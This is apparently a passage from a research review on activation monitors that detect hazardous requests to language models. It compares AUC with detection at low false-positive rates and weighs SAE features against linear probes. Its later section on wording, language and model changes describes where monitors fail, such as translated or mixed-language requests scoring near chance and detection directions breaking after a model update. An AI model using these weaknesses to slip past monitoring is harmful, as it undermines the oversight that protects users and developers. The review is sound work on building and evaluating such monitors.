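AUC covers every possible threshold, including ones that no monitor could use in practice. Two hypothetical detectors, each with an AUC of 0.95, can therefore perform very differently at a false-positive rate of 1%. The first ranks 90% of hazardous texts above every harmless text and the other 10% at random, so it detects about 90% of hazardous texts. The second ranks 5% of harmless texts above every hazardous text and the other 95% below. It detects no hazardous texts, because a threshold high enough to flag only 1% of harmless texts is above the score of every hazardous text.

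SPECS is an average of pairwise AUCs, so it has the same limitation. Tau contains even less information about error rates, because it uses only each corpus's average response.

Real detectors show the same effect. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) compares ways of finding a direction in a model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Two of them had average AUCs of 0.982 and 0.975 across 12 models, but detected 79.7% and 70.6% of harmful requests at a 1% false positive rate. A separate safety classifier had an AUC of 0.94 and detected only 30%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents with an AUC of 0.957 that detected 64% of its targets at a threshold meant to keep false positives to 5%.

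A monitor can have a low overall false-positive rate and still wrongly flag much of the near-neighbour text it sees. Suppose 1% of harmless queries are about ordinary virology, and a monitor flags half of these and 0.5% of the rest. Its overall false-positive rate would be about 1%, but virologists would find it unusable. Researchers should report the false-positive rate on near-neighbour text separately, at the threshold they intend to use.

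Showing that a monitor has a low false-positive rate takes a lot of text. As a rule of thumb, if a monitor raises no false alarms on n independent texts, we can be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below 3/n. Llorente-Saguer's evaluation data come partly from a set of 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. If a monitor raised no false alarms on all 250, that would show only that its rate is probably below 1.2%. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 prompts without a false alarm.

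In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to detect misuse from a language model's activations at every token. They set its threshold to flag at most 5% of challenging harmless sessions. In new sessions it detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. Harmful and harmless sessions can look similar, because activities such as network scanning can be legitimate or criminal depending on their purpose. The result is good evidence that activations can be used to distinguish harmful text from similar harmless text, but the monitor learned from over a million labelled passages and isn't a single located component.

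### Features compared with probes

A *linear probe* is a simpler classifier that multiplies each activation in a layer by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers set the weights by training the probe on labelled texts. Unlike a search for specific components, a probe can use components that aren't specific to the hazard. For example, one component might have an activation of 8 on both hazardous text and virology text, and another might have an activation of 8 on virology text alone. Neither is specific to hazardous text, but subtracting the second activation from the first gives 8 for hazardous text and 0 for virology text.

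Single SAE features are usually worse detectors than probes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tests whether a model's activations reveal that a question is answerable. The best features reached an accuracy of about 0.8, and linear probes reached 0.9. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) finds larger gaps in a model of protein structure. For helices and strands, two common structures, the best feature had F1 scores of 0.73 and 0.51, while the probe had 0.85 and 0.82. A probe trained on all the SAE features together recovered about 97% of the original probe's F1, so most of the information was spread over many features.

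Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested sparse autoencoder (SAE) features on 113 classification tasks. They trained probes on the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between the two classes, and compared them with standard classifiers trained on all the activations. The feature probes outperformed the standard classifiers on only 2.2% of the tasks. On average, they also didn't help when there were few examples, when one class was rare, or when some labels were wrong. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports that a newer type of SAE improves only marginally on older ones on the same 113 tasks.

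OpenAI researchers Tillman and Mossing (2025) trained probes on sparse autoencoder features, using each feature's highest activation anywhere in a passage (*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*). With enough training data, probes on about 1,000 features generally outperformed probes on the raw activations at the last token. Probes on just ten features were competitive for detecting harassment.

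Part of this advantage may come from reading the whole passage. When Kantamneni and colleagues used features from the whole passage, the features' win rate rose to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the competing probes could also use every token.

How researchers select a small set of features also matters, because a difference between averages favours strongly active features. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) cites a finding by Kantamneni and colleagues that correcting for each feature's scale helps with fewer than 32 features. A specificity score based on ratios makes a similar correction, so it could be more useful for choosing ten features than 1,000.

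Harmless text is plentiful even if labelled hazardous text is scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes to detect spam using only 1 to 10 spam examples. Training with 1,750 harmless emails, rather than equal numbers of spam and harmless emails, raised detection at a 1% false positive rate by about nine percentage points on average for the five best probes. The same change lowered detection on text messages by about three points, so the extra harmless examples helped most when the new text resembled the training text.

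Features have a clearer advantage when there are no hazardous examples. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) looks for text that is unusual compared with safe text. For one method, switching from raw activations to SAE features raised the average AUC from 0.692 to 0.806. Features can also make a detector easier to inspect. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues found that their bioweapons classifier treated instructions about academic formatting as a sign of harmlessness, because such instructions often appeared in harmless training examples.

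Most of these comparisons use AUC, accuracy or F1, so they don't show whether features or probes would detect more hazardous queries at a very low false-positive rate.

### Changes of wording, language and model

A monitor will be used on text unlike its training data, so researchers should test it on new wordings and languages without adjusting the threshold. In one example from Bricken and colleagues, the raw-activation classifier labelled a harmless question about recovering from pneumonia differently when it was written in shorthand. The feature-based classifier labelled both versions harmless.

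Results for other languages conflict. On bioweapons prompts translated into several languages or encoded as strings of characters, Bricken and colleagues' feature classifier had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for a classifier on raw activations. But Tillman and Mossing found that feature probes trained on English transferred worse to other languages than raw-activation probes did. One possible reason is that Bricken and colleagues trained their SAE on extra biology text, while Tillman and Mossing didn't train theirs on data from the monitoring tasks.

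A single feature can miss a concept entirely when the language changes. Kantamneni and colleagues found one that detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, where it didn't fire on the phrase at all. A hazard-specific feature could likewise have a perfect Tau on English corpora and still miss the hazard in other languages. Training probes on more languages may not solve the problem. Li, Yang and colleagues found that probes scored near chance on requests that mixed languages, and retraining on ten languages didn't improve the average score.

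Updating the model can also break a monitor. Llorente-Saguer found directions that signal harmful requests in four families of base models, then applied them to the versions trained to follow instructions. In three families, the AUC fell by no more than 0.010. In the fourth, Gemma-3, it fell from 0.979 to 0.922, but detection at a 1% false-positive rate fell much further, from 75.1% to 17.5%. A direction fitted to the new version worked well again, so the signal was still present but the old direction no longer matched it. After each update, developers should measure detection and false positives again, including on near-neighbour text, before relying on the old components or threshold.
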